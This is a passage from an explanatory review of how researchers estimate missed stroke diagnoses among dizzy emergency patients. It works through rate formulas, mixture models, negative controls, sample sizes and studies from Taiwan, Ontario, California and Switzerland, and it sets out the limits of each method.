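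The remedy is to cut the period into shorter bins and recount the patients at the start of each:

*R*ⱼ = (1/*L*) × Σ (*d*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ)

Here *d*ⱼ is the number of events in bin *j*, *n*ⱼ is the number of patients still at risk when that bin begins, and Σ means adding over all the bins. If the bins are so short that each contains one event and starts just as it occurs, every term becomes 1/*n*ⱼ. The sum is then the Nelson-Aalen estimator, a standard measure of accumulated risk that fully accounts for people leaving.

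In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that about ten bins nearly always came close to the Nelson-Aalen result. A single bin was good enough if, in each 30-day period, no more than 10% of patients had the event and no more than 10% dropped out. Stroke after dizziness is far rarer than that, so in practice an analyst only needs to check the dropout rate.

The real example used a sample of one million people from Taiwan's national health insurance, which covers 99% of the population. Among 144,355 patients with dizziness whom clinics sent home, there were 340 strokes in days 1 to 30 and 168 in days 91 to 180, or 56 per 30 days in the later period. Dividing by the number of patients gives 30-day rates of 23.6 and 3.9 per 10,000, a difference of 19.7. The published excess is slightly lower, at 18.9, with a confidence interval of 16.5 to 21.4. Using up to 15 bins changed the published excess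 by less than 0.2%.

A bigger problem was the choice of patients. The dizziness visits took place between 2002 and 2009, but the researchers included only people still enrolled in 2010. The sample therefore excluded everyone who had died by then, and some of them must have been killed by a stroke soon after the visit. Adding more bins cannot correct this bias. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge it and limit their conclusions to the people in the sample.

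They also compared patients aged 40 or under, 41 to 60, and over 60. The excess per 10,000 visits differed between the groups, but the ratio of the early rate to the later rate did not. They conclude that younger people had less excess harm because they have fewer strokes, not because doctors diagnosed them better. This is compatible with the finding of Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues that young stroke patients were the most likely to have had a probable miss. A young person with dizziness is unlikely to be having a stroke, but one who is may be especially likely to go home with the wrong diagnosis.

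### Separating the early burst from the background

A 30-day total counts a stroke on day 2 the same as a stroke on day 29, although the earlier one is much more likely to be related to the dizziness. Zhu, Wang and Newman-Toker (2023), in *Misdiagnosis-related harm quantification through mixture models and harm measures*, proposed a mixture model that uses the expected change in risk over time. It treats the patients as a mix of two groups, one with a high risk that soon fades and one with only the constant background risk. The data don't identify which group each patient belongs to.

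A simplified version shows how this works. When strokes are rare, the expected number per day at *t* days after the visit is about

*r*(*t*) = *N* × [(*p*/*τ*)e^(−*t*/*τ*) + *λ*]

where *N* is the number of patients, *p* is the share who will have an early stroke linked to the index visit, *τ* is the average delay before those strokes in days, *λ* is the background risk per patient per day, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A computer finds the values of *p*, *τ* and *λ* that make the recorded stroke dates most probable. The excess is then *N* × *p*, and the analyst never has to decide on which day the early period ends.

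For the invented cohort of 10,000, an average delay of 2.2 days and a *p* of 0.15% closely match the first-month counts in the earlier table of windows. The background is one stroke every six days. The model also gives the chance that a stroke on a particular day belongs to the early burst:

*q*(*t*) = (*p*/*τ*)e^(−*t*/*τ*) / [(*p*/*τ*)e^(−*t*/*τ*) + *λ*]

This comes to 94% on day 2, 52% on day 8 and under 1% on day 20. So although 15 of the 20 strokes in the first month were excess, the woman's stroke on day 8 is about as likely to be a coincidence as a missed diagnosis, based on the dates alone.

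That answer depends heavily on the assumed curve. Slower causes, such as a torn neck artery, would make the early burst tail off more slowly, which would raise her chance of belonging to it. So it matters that Zhu, Wang and Newman-Toker also developed a test of how well the model fits the data. Their full version is a regression in which the risks can vary with patients' characteristics, so it can be used to compare hospitals whose patients differ and to look for the kinds of patient most likely to come to harm. In the Taiwanese data, it indicated that diagnosis was better in specialist hospitals than in general ones.

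### General and specialist clinics in Taiwan

Chang, Bery and colleagues (2022), in *Stroke hospitalization after misdiagnosis of "benign dizziness"*, made a similar comparison between generalists and specialists, using the same 144,355 patients. Family doctors and general internists had seen 117,117 of them, and neurologists and ear, nose and throat specialists the other 27,238. The researchers matched the specialists' patients by propensity score with similar patients from general care and used each group's own later rate as the baseline.

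In the first 30 days after the visit, 76 of the matched general-care patients had a stroke, compared with 35 of the specialists' patients, a relative risk of 2.2. Subtracting the background rate leaves an excess of 24.9 strokes per 10,000 visits in general care and 10.6 in specialist care. In days 91 to 360, the relative risk was only 1.3, which could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues argue that the gap would have lasted if general-care patients had been more prone to strokes. Because it mostly closed, they attribute the early gap to misdiagnosis.

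This is a sensible use of the later rate, but the study's supplementary materials contain two reasons for caution. In one check, the researchers left out patients who had a brain scan at the first visit or saw a neurologist within three days, since their doctors may have suspected a stroke. The early relative risk was then 2.4, but the later one rose to 1.9, too large to attribute to chance. The researchers describe these results as similar to the main ones, but the later result is not very similar. It suggests that the matching may have left general-care patients with a higher background risk. Subtracting each group's own baseline would correct for much of that difference, but the later result still weakens the argument that the gap closed.

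The other concern is how long patients waited. Within 7 days of the visit, there were 66 strokes in the matched general-care group and 19 in the specialist group. From day 8 to day 30, there were 10 in the general-care group and 16 in the specialist group, so the whole gap arose in the first week. Better diagnosis by specialists would produce this pattern, but so would a delay of a few days in reaching them, because patients who had a stroke while waiting would never appear in the specialist group. The researchers believe the waits were similar, but they base this on their experience of the Taiwanese health system, not on recorded dates. About half of the strokes that follow a TIA occur in the first two days, so even a short difference in waiting time could matter.

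The definition of stroke was also broad. About a fifth of the hospital stays counted in the matched groups had codes for a TIA or a related temporary loss of blood flow. Restricting the count to strokes caused by a blocked artery made little difference; the early relative risk was 2.3.

Small excess rates can still add up to many people. Across all clinic types, the researchers put the excess at 16.9 per 10,000 visits, which would mean about 870 people harmed each year in Taiwan. They estimate about 12,000 for the United States, assuming American clinics miss strokes at the same rate.

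### How many patients are enough

The precision of these estimates depends mainly on the number of strokes, and much less on the number of patients. If strokes occur independently, a count of *d* has a margin of error of roughly 2√*d* either way. For 10 strokes that is about 60% of the count, for 50 it is 28%, and for 100 it is 20%. A common rule of thumb therefore asks for at least 50 to 100 outcome events. The number of patients needed is

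*n* = *d* / *r*

where *d* is the number of events wanted and *r* is the share of patients who have one.

| Share of patients with the outcome | Patients needed for 50 events | Patients needed for 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Just under 0.2% of patients in the Ontario study had a stroke, so finding 76 strokes took a whole province and more than 40,000 patients. Dhaliwal and Shojania describe SPADE as a way to analyse tens of thousands of patient encounters. At a rate of 2%, a few hospitals can be enough. The Sudbury researchers assumed that 2% of patients would have a serious cause of their dizziness and planned for 4,450 patients. They enrolled 4,559 at three emergency departments and found 104 with a serious cause, including cases that were not missed.

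Most single hospitals have far too few discharges to give a reliable estimate when the outcome is rare. A test of the Johns Hopkins measure on Medicare patients covered 967 emergency departments with 383,017 eligible discharges over three years, or about 400 each. At a rate of 0.2%, a department of that size would average less than one stroke, and a single stroke would move its observed rate from zero to 25 per 10,000. The average excess was 17.7 per 10,000, close to the Ontario and Taiwanese figures, but more than a quarter of the departments had a negative excess. Misdiagnosis cannot prevent strokes, so a negative excess mostly means that a department happened to have few strokes in the first month. The test included only the busier departments, those with at least 250 eligible discharges.

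Even 100 events may be too few if most of them are background. With 100 strokes observed and 10 expected, the excess is 90, give or take about 20. With 80 expected, the excess is 20, with the same margin of error, so it could be zero. A comparison between two groups needs enough events in each. The Taiwanese specialists' patients had only 35 strokes, which is one reason the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 1.5 to 3.2. A hospital can pool several years of visits to count more events, but by the time it has 50 strokes, many of the doctors who saw the first patients may have left.

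## Were the later strokes really missed at the first visit?

The studies in Ontario and Taiwan found more strokes in the weeks after a dizziness visit than the background rate would explain, but that alone does not show that doctors missed them. In some of these patients, a small stroke or TIA caused the dizziness and the doctor mistook it for an ear problem. Others may have had a new stroke, perhaps because they had diabetes or high blood pressure, which can cause both dizziness and a later stroke. In others, poor blood flow to the brain caused the dizziness but left no sign that an examination or scan could have found that day, which makes the diagnosis an error but not a missed opportunity.

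Subtracting the background rate removes most of the coincidental strokes. It may not remove strokes that share a cause with the dizziness, and it cannot distinguish a stroke that a doctor overlooked from one that nobody could have detected at the first visit.

### A rise in strokes without a rise in heart attacks

The timing of the later strokes is the easiest thing to check. *Risk of vascular events in emergency department patients discharged home* (Kim, Fullerton and Johnston, 2011), a study of 31,159 patients in California, found 30.2 strokes per 10,000 patients in the first month and 6.5 per 10,000 a month after that. That is about 94 strokes in the first month, compared with the 20 expected at the later rate.

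Lasting conditions such as diabetes cannot easily produce that pattern, but a sudden illness could. Someone whose heart has just begun to beat irregularly might feel dizzy on Monday without having a stroke, then have one on Thursday.

A negative control, an outcome that should not rise if the proposed explanation is right, helps with part of this problem. If doctors are missing strokes, the dizzy patients should have extra strokes but no extra heart attacks, whereas if the patients are simply unwell, they should have more of both. Liberman and Newman-Toker report that heart attack admissions in the California data stayed low and steady after the visit. Kerber, Zahuranec and colleagues (2014), in *Stroke Risk after Nonstroke Emergency Department Dizziness Presentations*, note that researchers in Taiwan found the same contrast, and that patients who had come in for other reasons showed no steep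 early rise in strokes.

About 0.32% of the California patients had a heart attack or another serious heart event within 180 days, or roughly 17 people a month. With so few events, a 50% rise in the first month could be mistaken for chance. But the stroke rate was more than four times as high in the first month as later, so general ill health can account for only a small part of the difference.

The control has two weaknesses. Emergency doctors often check the heart of a dizzy patient and admit anyone with obvious heart trouble, which removes some future heart attacks from the discharged group. And some conditions, such as an irregular heartbeat that sends clots to the brain, raise the risk of stroke much more than the risk of heart attack, so a flat heart attack rate does not rule them out.

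Researchers can also use a positive control, an outcome that should rise if the explanation is right. Liberman and Newman-Toker name bleeding in the brain as a positive control for dizziness. Yet in their list of validity checks, they give as an example of a plausible pattern that dizziness predicts strokes from blocked arteries but not bleeding. The test is weak if a rise and no rise can both count in the method's favour. An analyst can avoid this by writing down the expected result before looking at the data.

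### Where in the brain the strokes occurred

The brainstem and cerebellum, which control balance, get their blood from arteries at the back of the neck. Arteries at the front supply most of the rest of the brain. A missed stroke that caused dizziness should therefore usually involve the back arteries, while unrelated strokes should more often involve the front ones.

Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk of stroke in emergency department patients with acute dizziness*, examined this at a hospital in Chiayi, southern Taiwan. (They are a different team from the one that compared general and specialist clinics.) Of 24,266 adults who came to the emergency department with dizziness, 589 received a stroke diagnosis at that visit. Among the other 23,677, 95 had a stroke within seven days and another 200 had one later in the year. The 589 diagnosed patients show what strokes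 look like when doctors recognise them in people with dizziness.

| | Diagnosed at the visit (589) | Within 7 days (95) | Days 8 to 365 (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke at the back of the brain | 56% | 54% | 33% |
| Stroke at the front | 26% | 29% | 46% |
| Both | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Location unknown | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Patient had high blood pressure | 78% | 43% | 70% |
| Patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | 11% | 4% | 8% |

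In location, the early strokes closely match the ones that doctors recognised, and the late strokes do not. This allows a rough estimate of the share of early strokes that were linked to the dizziness. Call that share *s*, and assume that linked strokes have the same locations as the recognised ones and that unrelated strokes have the same locations as the late ones. Then

53.7 = 55.9*s* + 32.5(1 − *s*)

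which gives *s* = 0.91. With only 95 early strokes, the true share could be anywhere from about half to all of them. A comparison with other patients gives a similar answer. In the first week, 91 of the matched dizzy patients had a stroke, compared with 16 of the same number of patients who had come in with abdominal or flank pain, so about 82% of the early strokes were excess. Patients who reached day 90 without a stroke had only about 22% more risk than the comparison group from then on, which could be chance.

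High blood pressure was much less common in the early group than among the other stroke patients. If the early group's strokes had been new ones in people already at high risk, it should have been about as common in both groups. Chang and colleagues suggest that the lack of risk factors gave doctors a "false sense of safety". Still, these were not low-risk patients, since 17% had had a stroke before, compared with 6% of all the dizzy patients sent home.

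The early strokes were also more severe than those diagnosed at the visit. Delayed treatment might explain this, but so might selection, because a patient whose missed stroke stays mild has little reason to come back. Those who did return would then have mostly severe strokes even if the delay did no harm.

### The evidence from Texas and southern California

Two American studies found a different pattern. In a 2014 study covering every emergency department in one Texas county, Kerber and colleagues followed 1,245 patients aged 45 or over whose dizziness did not seem to come from a stroke. Neurologists checked the records of each later stroke. Only three of the 15 strokes were in the cerebellum, the brainstem or the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain).

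Six of the 15 strokes came within two days. At the study's overall rate of 13.2 strokes per 1,000 patients a year, a group this size would have about 0.09 strokes in two days, so coincidence cannot explain six. A stroke that appears this soon may be the original one still developing. These cases are the most useful for finding missed diagnoses, though that possibility would be a reason to leave them out of an estimate of *future* stroke risk.

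The six strokes do not all fit one explanation. Two were at the back of the brain. In one of those, the radiologist saw nothing new on the MRI but the treating neurologist saw a stroke in the brainstem, so a study that relied on radiology reports would have recorded no lesion. The other four were in areas that neurologists do not usually associate with dizziness. One of these four patients, aged 49, had a blood pressure of 209/93 at the first visit, and the doctor diagnosed dizziness and dangerously high blood pressure. The blood pressure could have caused the dizziness first and the stroke later, in which case there was no stroke to find at the first visit.

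The larger study, by Kerber and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente in southern California, followed 77,315 discharged patients. Within 30 days, 94 of them (0.12%) were hospitalized with a stroke, and 33 (0.04%) died there or left for a nursing facility, a hospice or similar care. The researchers used the place of discharge as a stand-in for disability, which is imperfect because about a quarter of the patients who went home could not walk or look after themselves without help.

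More than half of the strokes were at the front of the brain by either of the paper's two counts. The abstract gives 55 of 94 (59%). The results section gives 52 (55%) at the front, 38 (40%) at the back, six with no visible lesion and two with no scan available. Those figures add up to 98, not 94, so four patients presumably had lesions in both places. The abstract's 55 may be the percentage from the results section, copied by mistake as a count.

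Kerber and colleagues infer that missed strokes are rarer than the 1 in 830 patients who had a later stroke. They estimate from the Ontario comparison with kidney-stone patients that at least 10% of later strokes are unrelated to the dizziness. Others may be only indirectly related, through diabetes or high blood pressure. The location and type of the later strokes also support the inference. Many were at the front of the brain, and only 78% came from blocked arteries, whereas the researchers would expect at least 90% among missed strokes that had caused dizziness. The argument from stroke type is weaker than it looks, because in Chiayi only 86% of the strokes that doctors recognised at the visit came from blocked arteries.

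The same paper's figures on timing support a narrower version of this conclusion: fewer than 94 strokes were missed, but coincidence cannot account for most of those in the first week. Of the 94 strokes, 26 had occurred by day 2 and 58 by day 7. The other 36 were spread over the next 23 days, at about 1.6 a day. At that rate there would have been 11 strokes in the first week, about 47 fewer than actually occurred. Those 47 amount to 1 in 1,650 discharges. This is probably an underestimate of missed strokes, since some strokes after day 7 may also have been linked to the dizziness.

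About 40% of the Kaiser patients had a lesion at the back of the brain, alone or together with one at the front. In Chiayi, 66% of the early strokes and 46% of the late ones included a lesion at the back. By location, then, the Kaiser strokes look more like late ones, which is hard to reconcile with their timing. Kerber and colleagues report location by disability but not by day, so it is unclear whether the strokes in the first week were mostly at the back.

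The definition of dizziness may explain some of the difference. The Kaiser study included patients who complained of light-headedness or trouble walking, and a stroke at the front of the brain can make walking difficult. A doctor who sends such a patient home has still missed a stroke. A clot from the heart could also briefly block an artery at the back of the brain, causing dizziness, and a second clot could cause a stroke at the front a few days later. The first doctor would then have missed a TIA, although the later scan would suggest otherwise.

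Another reply is that admission counts leave out minor strokes that never led to admission. Liberman and Newman-Toker reason that fewer than 20% of people with a TIA or minor stroke have a major stroke within 90 days, so there should be at least five missed diagnoses for each one that leads to a major stroke. *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness*, a 2026 review, reports that stroke accounts for 3.2% to 5.5% of emergency visits for acute dizziness. In studies that gave every patient an MRI, the figure was 24%. Those studies may have involved sicker patients than most hospitals see, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that ordinary care overlooks many small strokes. This is a good argument that diagnostic errors are more common than the Kaiser figures suggest, but it does not change the finding that, within a month, about 1 patient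 in 2,500 was dead or disabled after a stroke.

The disagreement affects what hospitals should do, because better diagnosis can help people whose first stroke or TIA went unrecognised, but not people whose dizziness had another cause. Kerber and colleagues suggest that lowering blood pressure and other risks in most dizzy patients might prevent more strokes than trying to identify the few who are having one. The same journal also published an editorial on the subject, *Spin Control: Reframing Dizziness Evaluation in the Emergency Department* (Oostema, 2025).

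### Going back to the first visit

None of these comparisons can show whether the doctor could have made the right diagnosis. That requires examining what happened at the first visit. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, the nine-state study, calls for further research using chart review to confirm its findings.

A reviewer can sometimes find a clear answer in the chart, such as a nurse's note that the patient was staggering, but often there isn't one. In the Texas study, 2.6% of the dizzy patients had an MRI at the first visit and a neurologist saw 1.3%. If nobody tested the patient's eye movements, a reviewer can criticise the omission but cannot tell what the test would have shown.

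Liberman and Newman-Toker cite evidence that patients who have a brain scan before going home with "benign" dizziness are more likely to return with a stroke. They take this as a sign of poor diagnosis, since CT scans miss most fresh strokes and a normal result can falsely reassure doctors. In Texas, 12 of the 15 patients who later had a stroke had a CT scan at the first visit, compared with about half of the others. In the Kaiser study the gap was small, at 40% against 34%. But doctors tend to scan the patients they are worried about, so the scanned group would have more strokes even if normal results never misled doctors.

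Doctors can also check a diagnosis by examining the patient again. *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness* compared emergency diagnoses with those from a follow-up visit and counted any change as an error. This can catch mistakes that never lead to an admission. However, symptoms fade and new ones appear, so a changed diagnosis does not always mean the first doctor could have reached the later one.

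### Checking the method against a known answer

Liberman and Newman-Toker acknowledge that nobody had directly validated SPADE against an independent gold standard. To validate it this way, researchers would need to know what was wrong with each patient at the first visit, without using later admissions to find out. Routine care rarely produces that information, and chart review is a poor substitute because records have gaps and reviewers are subject to hindsight. Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest using video recordings of consultations or data from the AVERT trial.

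AVERT tested video-oculography, in which a patient wears goggles that record small eye movements. Some of these movements differ between inner-ear disease and stroke. *Remote Expert Diagnosis by Video-Oculography is More Accurate Than In-Person ED Diagnosis* (Badihian, Zee and colleagues, 2022) reported preliminary results from 130 patients at six hospitals. The researchers compared the emergency team's diagnosis with that of a specialist who saw only the recordings and a short summary. A panel then determined the true cause using an MRI, a full examination a week later and a month of follow-up. The researchers left out 21 patients for whom the panel could not determine the cause.

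Choosing among three broad categories, the specialist was right 72.5% of the time and the emergency teams 22.9%. Most of the specialist's advantage came from inner-ear disorders. The specialist recognised 70% of the cases of positional vertigo, against 9% for the emergency teams. Of the 14 strokes, the specialist recognised eight and the emergency teams six, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the specialist because he or she sat on the panel that decided the right answers.

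The six strokes that the specialist missed are as interesting here as the eight that the emergency teams missed. They suggest that some strokes would be missed even with a much better examination than most patients get. But 14 strokes are far too few to test SPADE, and patients with a wrong first diagnosis were not necessarily sent home. The trial ended in March 2023, according to BiotechHunter's *Acute Video-oculography for Vertigo in Emergency Rooms for Rapid Triage (AVERT)*, a copy of its registry entry.

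### Would better diagnosis lower the later rate?

Liberman and Newman-Toker think the most compelling validation would be to "flatten the hump", that is, to reduce the early excess of strokes by improving diagnosis. Unlike the other checks, which look for patterns that missed strokes would produce, this one changes the supposed cause and measures whether the effect changes. If hospitals diagnosed dizziness better and the early excess fell, while heart attacks and late strokes stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the excess was at least partly due to missed diagnoses.

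A fall in the excess could still mislead, because a hospital that admitted more dizzy patients would have fewer strokes among those it sent home, even if the admitted patients fared no better. The fall would show that the measure responds to missed diagnoses, but not that anyone avoided harm. If the excess did not fall, the doctors might still have recognised more strokes and TIAs but had no treatment that prevented the next one.

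The rarity of later strokes makes such a trial difficult. Kerber and colleagues calculate that detecting a 50% fall in death and disability would take more than 200,000 visits. A standard approximation shows where this comes from. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each of two equal groups needs about

*n* = 7.84(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the risks without and with better diagnosis. Halving the Kaiser study's 0.04% risk of death or disability takes about 110,000 patients in each group. Halving its 0.12% risk of any stroke admission takes about 39,000. Since about half of the 94 Kaiser strokes were excess by the timing calculation, halving the admissions would mean preventing nearly every missed one.

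Another disease might be easier to try first. Dhaliwal and Shojania recommend starting with diagnostic errors that have a proven remedy, such as missed spinal epidural abscess, an infection next to the spinal cord that doctors can mistake for ordinary back pain. A protocol that combines a risk factor check with two blood tests has already shortened delays in diagnosing it. A health system could introduce the protocol and see whether later admissions for missed abscesses fall.

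For dizziness, Newman-Toker leads a proposed trial called VERTIGO, described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Looking for Interested Site Partners for a Clinical Trial Proposal*. About 27 emergency departments would start by using brain scans as the first test for dizzy patients, and each would switch at a randomly chosen time to eye-movement recordings that a specialist would interpret remotely. The trial would include about 5,212 patients and run from March 2027 to February 2032, with the first year spent testing feasibility. It was still a proposal in early 2026, when Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tele-Dizzy Consultation and Trial Opportunities for External Health Sites* gave 5 May as the deadline for the full funding application.

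VERTIGO's main outcomes would be the number of strokes correctly diagnosed and patients' quality of life. Stroke admissions after discharge are a secondary outcome, and the trial would probably be too small to show whether better diagnosis flattens the hump. If every patient went home and 0.5% had a stroke within 30 days, as in Chiayi, there would be about 13 later strokes in each half of the trial. Even if the new method halved that number, the difference between 13 and 6 or 7 could be chance. The trial would enrol patients with more risk factors, so the rate might be higher, but it would have to be several times higher for the trial to detect an effect.

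## Errors that later records never show

Most patients whose doctor misses a small stroke or TIA never have a major stroke, so no later record shows the mistake. Of those who have one, some go to a different hospital, some die at home and some get the wrong diagnosis code. A count of later strokes therefore understates how often doctors miss the first one, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

### Mistakes that do no recorded harm

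Liberman and Newman-Toker's estimate of at least five missed diagnoses for every major stroke comes from a simple division. If *E* is the excess of later strokes and *p* is the chance that an unrecognised TIA or minor stroke leads to a major one, the number of missed diagnoses is

*M* = *E* / *p*

The excess in the Ontario study was about 1.6 strokes per 1,000 patients sent home with an inner-ear diagnosis. The result depends heavily on *p*, and the studies of stroke risk described earlier suggest values of *p* well below 20%.

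| Assumed 90-day risk of a stroke | Where the figure comes from | Missed diagnoses per 1,000 discharges |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Liberman and Newman-Toker's upper limit | 8 |
| 9.8% | Oxfordshire patients who received neither aspirin nor a similar drug | 16 |
| 4.7% | Pooled studies of TIA | 34 |

These figures assume that patients with a missed diagnosis have later strokes as often as the patients in those studies. Their rate may be lower, because doctors are more likely to overlook mild cases, or higher, because they go untreated. Some already have partial protection, though. About a quarter of the dizzy patients whom Kerber and colleagues followed were already taking an anti-clotting drug when they came in.

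The division also assumes that each later admission was for a new stroke. Some patients are sent home during a stroke and come back two days later because they still can't walk. Each of them accounts for one missed diagnosis and one admission, so they shouldn't be multiplied by five. If half of the Ontario excess were patients like this, the figure in the 20% row would fall from 8 missed diagnoses per 1,000 to 4.8. So "at least fivefold" is a reasonable guess but not a strict minimum.

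Reviewers at a Spanish hospital looked for diagnostic errors across all diseases, both in patients who had come back and in those who had not. Their results imply, as a rough estimate, that 96% of the errors were in patients who had not come back, according to Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*.

### Patients who go elsewhere

Liberman and Newman-Toker cite a one-year study of five health systems in which 25% of emergency patients who made a return visit went to a different system. In the study of missed subarachnoid haemorrhage, 37% of the misdiagnosed patients made their return visit to a different hospital. Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest that misdiagnosed patients may be especially likely to go elsewhere. That is plausible, since a patient who got no help at one hospital has a reason to try another, but the two figures come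 from different kinds of patients and different places.

Kerber and colleagues found 20 of the 94 later strokes in their study (21%) through claims for care outside Kaiser Permanente's network. The share was 33% among strokes that ended in death or disability and 15% among the rest. This may be because ambulances take very ill patients to the nearest hospital, even if it is outside the network. The difference could also be partly chance, because only 33 strokes ended in death or disability. A single hospital would probably miss more than 21% of later strokes, because Kaiser's own records cover 13 medical centres.

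The researchers also searched a national register of deaths and found four people who had died of a stroke without being admitted to hospital for it. Adding them raised the number of strokes by only 4%, from 94 to 98, but the number of deaths and disabilities by 12%, from 33 to 37. Diagnosis codes also miss some strokes, generally identifying a little over 82% of them.

These losses add up. Suppose doctors miss 500 small strokes and TIAs, and 100 of these patients later have a major stroke. At the Kaiser rates, about 4 would die without being admitted, 20 would go to an outside hospital, and the codes would miss 14 of the remaining 76. A health system that relied on its own records would count 62 of the major strokes and so detect about an eighth of the 500 errors. If only 50 patients had a major stroke, it would detect about a sixteenth.

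### Finding more by looking harder

The number of recorded strokes also depends on how carefully anyone looks for them. *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 21 studies of how many dizzy emergency patients were having a stroke, and grouped them by how each study identified the strokes.

| How the study identified strokes | Studies | Patients | Share with a stroke |
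|---|---|---|---|
| Codes or discharge summaries only | 4 | 108,433 | 2.4% |
| Clinical follow-up or several sources combined | 15 | 49,940 | 5.5% |
| MRI for every patient | 2 | 210 | 24.0% |

These figures do not show that codes miss nine strokes out of ten, mainly because of where the MRI studies were done and whom they enrolled. Both took place at large specialist or teaching hospitals, one in the Czech Republic and one in India, and the Indian study enrolled people whose vertigo had started suddenly, a narrower group than everyone who complains of dizziness. Chance is a smaller problem, because even with 210 patients the confidence interval for the MRI figure runs from 18% to 30%. Small studies in general found strokes in a much higher share of patients (14.9%) than studies with at least 500 patients did (3.0%). Scanning everyone is easy only in small studies, and a small study with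 an unremarkable result is less likely to be published.

Lin and colleagues also pooled nine studies of isolated dizziness, which is dizziness without signs such as slurred speech or a weak limb. These patients are more alike, so the comparison is fairer. The share with a stroke was 19.5% in studies that relied on MRI and 10.0% in those that relied on clinical follow-up. Scanning everyone may therefore roughly double the number of strokes found, though even this difference could be due to chance. The choice of patients probably explains much of the rest of the tenfold gap.

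The stroke rate in the isolated-dizziness studies is another sign of selection. Across all nine, 13.9% of patients had a stroke, compared with 5.5% of dizzy patients in general, even though people with no other signs of stroke should be less likely to be having one. Lin and colleagues attribute the higher rate partly to more scanning and partly to differences between hospitals and regions.

MRI scans can raise or lower a hospital's rate of later strokes. Scanning at the first visit may lower the rate by catching a stroke that the doctor would have missed. But if the patient returns, a scan may raise the rate by revealing a small stroke that another hospital would have again diagnosed as dizziness. A hospital that investigates returning patients thoroughly can therefore look worse than one that doesn't. Economists have developed corrections for this problem.

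### Examining the patients again

*Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness* uses records from a hospital's dizziness clinic in Bern, Switzerland. The clinic re-examined 662 of the hospital's 1,535 emergency patients in the study within 90 days, and the diagnosis changed in 31.4% of those 662. In 29 of them (4.4%), the clinic diagnosed a stroke or TIA that the emergency department had not.

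Only six of the 29 had left with a specific harmless explanation, such as an inner-ear disorder. The other 23 had "unknown" as their first diagnosis. The study used that label whenever a doctor listed more than one possible cause, so some of those doctors may well have listed stroke.

The treating doctors chose whom to send for follow-up, presumably the patients they were unsure about. If none of the other 873 patients had a missed stroke or TIA, the rate across the whole group would be 19 per 1,000, which is within the range of 8 to 34 calculated from the Ontario excess. However, Bern is a referral hospital that sees more dangerous cases, and 58% of its dizzy patients had an MRI at the first visit.

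### Two studies at the same hospitals

In *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, Newman-Toker argues that retrospective chart reviews miss most diagnostic harm. He cites two studies at the same two Ottawa hospitals. One followed patients forward, telephoning those who had gone home, and the other reviewed the charts of patients who came back within seven days. The first study found a rate of harmful diagnostic errors 18 times that of the second, and a rate of resulting deaths 27 times as high. Both ratios come from the 2022 review by Newman-Toker and colleagues and are based on small counts.

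| | Follow-up of enrolled patients | Chart review of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or visits covered | 503 | 13,495 |
| Harmful diagnostic errors | 10 (2.0%) | about 15 (0.11%) |
| Deaths from a diagnostic error | 1 (0.20%) | 1 (0.0074%) |

Each study found one death, so the 27 is just 13,495 divided by 503.

In *Adverse events among patients registered in high-acuity areas of the emergency department*, Calder, Forster and colleagues (2010) looked for injuries caused by care, including harm from a wrong diagnosis. They called discharged patients about two weeks after the visit and read the hospital charts of those admitted. The share of discharged patients with a preventable injury was 4.1% with or without the findings that came only from the calls. The one death, which the researchers found in a chart, was of an admitted patient whose torn aorta took doctors seven hours to diagnose.

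The two studies also covered different patients. Calder and colleagues enrolled people from the resuscitation and observation areas, who tend to be sicker, while the chart review covered all emergency visits. Calder and colleagues also included problems found during the first hospital stay, which a search for return visits would mostly miss. Three of the ten diagnostic errors they found were in admitted patients.

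The two studies also reviewed cases differently. In the chart review, nurses screened out 712 of the 923 return visits before review by an emergency doctor. In 260 of those cases, the patient had left without being seen or had gone straight to another department, so the reviewers had too little information to judge. They attributed 5.7% of the returns to an injury from care. In the earlier study, reviewers did so for 21 of the 78 discharged patients with a warning sign (27%). Better tracking of patients cannot explain that difference, because it arose among patients the researchers had already found.

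The Ottawa studies are good evidence that triggered chart review finds too little, but they don't justify multiplying its results by 18. The ratio was smaller in another comparison in the 2022 review. When a trauma team switched from searching old records to checking patients prospectively, the share of patients found to have a missed fracture rose from 2% to 9%.

### False alarms and minor illness

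Wrongly diagnosing a serious disease leaves even less evidence than missing one. If a doctor mistakes an inner-ear disorder for a stroke, the patient goes into hospital, takes aspirin and gets better. The record shows a stroke with a good outcome, and no later event contradicts it. A clinic in Bern changed 18 of 132 initial stroke diagnoses, four of them to an inner-ear disorder. It could do this only because it examined the patients again.

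Charts don't reveal much unnecessary care either. Newman-Toker describes a study that sent actors to clinics as patients, so the researchers knew what care each one needed. Only 5% of the money spent on inappropriate tests and treatment could be identified from the charts.

Later records also rarely show missed diagnoses of illnesses that pass on their own. In the AVERT trial, emergency teams correctly diagnosed only 9 of 68 patients with harmless inner-ear disorders. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that US emergency departments misdiagnose more than 800,000 such cases each year, compared with fewer than 100,000 missed fractures. Yet inner-ear disorders don't appear in the top ten errors drawn from malpractice claims and incident reports, while fractures top those lists because an X-ray proves the mistake. Patients whose positional vertigo goes undiagnosed still miss a treatment that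 a doctor can give at the bedside.

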